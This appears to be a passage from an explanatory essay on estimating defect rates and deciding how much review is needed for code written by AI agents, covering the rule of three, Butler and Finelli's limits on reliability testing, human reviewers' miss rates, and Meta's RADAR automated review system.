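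Knowing when to stop looking for bugs in a whole program is harder. One method estimates the total number of bugs from the overlap between two searches. If one search finds 20 bugs, another finds 16, and 8 of them are the same, then the second search found 40% of the first search's bugs. If it also found 40% of all bugs, there are 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40 in total. But the estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same bugs. Song's two reviewers found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which gives an estimate of about 102. There were actually 150, so the two reviews had missed 65 errors, while the estimate implied they had missed 17.

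Each repair can also add a bug. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents one chance to repair each failed request, the share of chains that ended in working order rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The share in which an agent broke a previously passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

A made-up example shows how this can stop a loop from making progress. Suppose a program has 40 serious bugs. Each pass fixes half of the remaining bugs and also makes 20 needless changes in response to trivial or false reports. The first pass therefore makes 40 changes, 20 of them repairs. If one in twenty changes of either kind adds a serious bug, that pass removes 20 bugs and adds 2, leaving 22. After eight passes about two bugs remain, and the number stays there because each further pass adds as many as it removes. Without the needless changes, the number would keep falling. A team in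 this position should stop acting on trivial reports but keep looking for serious bugs.

The company pays for the search, but its customers bear much of the loss if it stops too early. Suppose another pass costs $500 and has a one in ten chance of finding a serious bug that would cost the company $2,000 and its customers $50,000. On average, the pass saves the company only $200, so the company will be tempted to stop, even though the pass saves $5,200 when customers' losses are included. Refunds or legal liability would give the company a reason to continue.

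### How many defects get through

The number of serious defects that reach users is:

```text
escaped defects = changes × share that are seriously defective × miss rate
```

Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day and 2% of them have a serious defect. That is 20 defects a day, or 7,300 a year. The checks together must miss fewer than one in 7,300 defects, or about 0.014%, for fewer than one a year to escape on average. A team that makes fewer changes, or has serious defects in a smaller share of them, can accept a higher miss rate.

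| Changes a day | Seriously defective | Defects a year | Miss rate that lets through one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 73 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 2% | 730 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 7,300 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 365 | 0.27% |

No single check has to be that good. If three checks each miss 5% of defects and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of defects, which is about 0.9 a year. Even a 5% miss rate is demanding, though, given that Song's best pair of reviews missed 43% of the planted errors.

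Whether the checks fail independently matters even more than how often each one misses a defect. If all three miss the same 1% of defects, perhaps because nobody has told the agents that only the owner may move money, at least 73 defects go undetected every year.

### Showing that a miss rate is low enough

A bank could run its checks on known defects and count the misses. If the checks catch all *n* defects, the bank can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It holds because checks with a miss rate of *p* have a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* defects, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

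| Defects tested, none missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 21,900 | 0.014% |

The last row equals three years of defects at 7,300 a year. Releasing the software and waiting for failures would take the bank just as long, because if one defect a year escapes on average, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

Testing the three checks separately takes far fewer defects only if their misses are independent, because only then can the three miss rates be multiplied. Sixty defects are enough to show that each check misses less than 5%, but independence also needs evidence. If the bank runs all three checks on the same 300 defects, it has a 95% chance of exposing a shared blind spot that covers 1% of defects. Ruling out one that covers 0.014% again takes 21,900 defects.

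The test defects must also resemble the ones agents actually produce, in the same proportions. Planted faults may be easier to find, so the best source is a private collection of the agents' own past mistakes, including those that reached customers. A check could still appear more reliable than it is if an agent has already written tests for those exact bugs. When the bank adopts a new model, the mix of mistakes may change, and the old evidence becomes weaker.

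The same rule limits what a staged release can show. Suppose the program handles a million requests a day and 1% of them go to the new version. After a day without a failure, the bank has seen 10,000 good requests, so the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At full scale, that could still mean 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the bank would notice any failure, but it might miss a few wrong balances.

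### Why tests can't establish extreme reliability

In 1993 Butler and Finelli applied similar reasoning to software on which lives depend, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a common requirement for such systems, a failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets it fails on average once in about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

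Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. For one of them, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

They also considered using three separately written programs and taking a vote. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, that is more than 300 times as often, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The bank has the same difficulty proving that its three checks don't miss the same errors.

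The argument is weaker for software that runs rarely. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test needs only about 16 days of testing to meet the same requirement. A monthly payroll calculation might be testable this way if testers had realistic inputs and a reliable way to tell whether the outputs were correct. But they would have to repeat the testing whenever an agent changed the program.

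Littlewood also finds, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognizes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

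### What human review adds

These limits apply equally to code that people have reviewed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a planted defect, such as a billing calculation that ignored refunds. They recognized the defect in 11 of 36 cases in the first round and 19 of 35 in the second, missing 69% and 46%. In 15 of the first-round cases, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, so in at least four they had the evidence but didn't recognize the defect.

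Human reviewers also comment less on each change as the volume of code grows. At the company that doubled its output with AI, He and colleagues found that pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

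Human review of AI-written code is still useful. A reviewer who catches half of the defects that automated checks miss halves the number that reach users, and may know a rule that nobody wrote down. *The End of Code Review* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that companies should give up human review because it provides no real assurance and can't keep up. But such a reviewer is not much of a safeguard if the automated checks are poor, because if they let through 100 defects a year, 50 still reach users.

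A team can measure what its reviewers add by having them examine a random sample of changes that the automated checks have already approved. If they find no serious defects in 3,000 changes, review would probably catch a serious defect in fewer than 0.1% of approved changes. Dropping review would then let through at most about four more serious defects a year for a team that makes 10 changes a day, but for a team that makes 1,000 a day, it could let through one more every day. The reviewers need to be careful in this test, since quick approvals would make the automated checks look better than they are.

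### Meta's experiment with less review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest working example. Meta's system, RADAR, first excludes sensitive code, such as code that must comply with financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and a language model must rate every part of the change safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The change must also pass Meta's automated validation.

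For changes written by its coding agent, Meta also checks the record of the runbook, which is a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Over the past 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no incidents and few reverts, and people must have rejected few of them. Each runbook has a daily limit, and an approved change waits for a while so a person can still stop it.

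RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. This shows that a company can remove much routine review without an obvious rise in incidents. But the comparison is weak evidence of the quality of RADAR's reviews, because RADAR handles the safest changes. In one example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents, so the other 90% would have an incident rate 13.5 times lower before anyone reviewed them. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

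By the rule of three, a runbook with no incidents in 300 changes could still have a true incident rate of 1%. At Meta's highest limit of 2,000 changes a day, that would mean 20 incidents a day. After 60 days without an incident at that limit, the rate is probably below one incident every 20 days. A company should therefore raise the daily limit gradually as a runbook's incident-free record grows.

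### When to stop reviewing the code

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends matching the review to the risk, so that a documentation change gets far less review than a dangerous change. For software whose failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as an internal reporting tool, a reasonable standard would be to catch all of 60 representative defects, then release in stages. That puts the miss rate below about 5%, much lower than that of the people in *Looks Fine to Me*. For an online shop or a bank, the standard should be higher and differ for each kind of bug.

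| Kind of bug | Evidence that would justify dropping routine review | Changes that people should still review |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No misses on 300 of the agents' own past defects, and a staged release that the team can reverse | New or changed business rules |
| Security | No misses on 300 past flaws of each important kind, tests of every entry point as a forbidden user, and repeated attacks by the best current model that find nothing | Login, permissions and encryption |
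| Corruption | No damage after a crash at every write or in simulated collisions, and a successful rehearsal of restoring the data | Migrations, deletions and changes to how the program stores data |

For correctness, if the checks catch all 300 defects in a test, their miss rate is below about 1%. If 2% of changes have serious defects, a team that makes 10 changes a day would then expect the checks to miss fewer than one serious defect a year. For a team that makes 1,000 changes a day, they could miss up to 73 a year. That team would need stronger evidence, or would have to limit automatic approval to changes that rarely have serious defects, as Meta does.

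For security, an overall miss rate can be misleading. If 290 of the 300 test flaws are memory errors and only 10 involve access control, catching all 300 shows only that the miss rate for access control is probably below 26%. Where possible, the team should rule out a whole class of flaw, for example by using a memory-safe language or proving that the code has no memory errors.

To check for data corruption, a harness can test a crash at every write in a particular run, so the team doesn't have to rely on a sample of crash points. The tests still have to vary the requests and their arrival order. The team must also be able to detect damage before the last good backup expires, and it should keep reviewing any code whose damage might take longer to appear.

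People should keep reviewing software that controls an aircraft or a medical device, because no practical amount of testing can show that automated checks are reliable enough for it. Human reviewers miss around half of the defects, so this software also needs proofs that it follows its most important rules, and separate safeguards that limit the harm when it fails.
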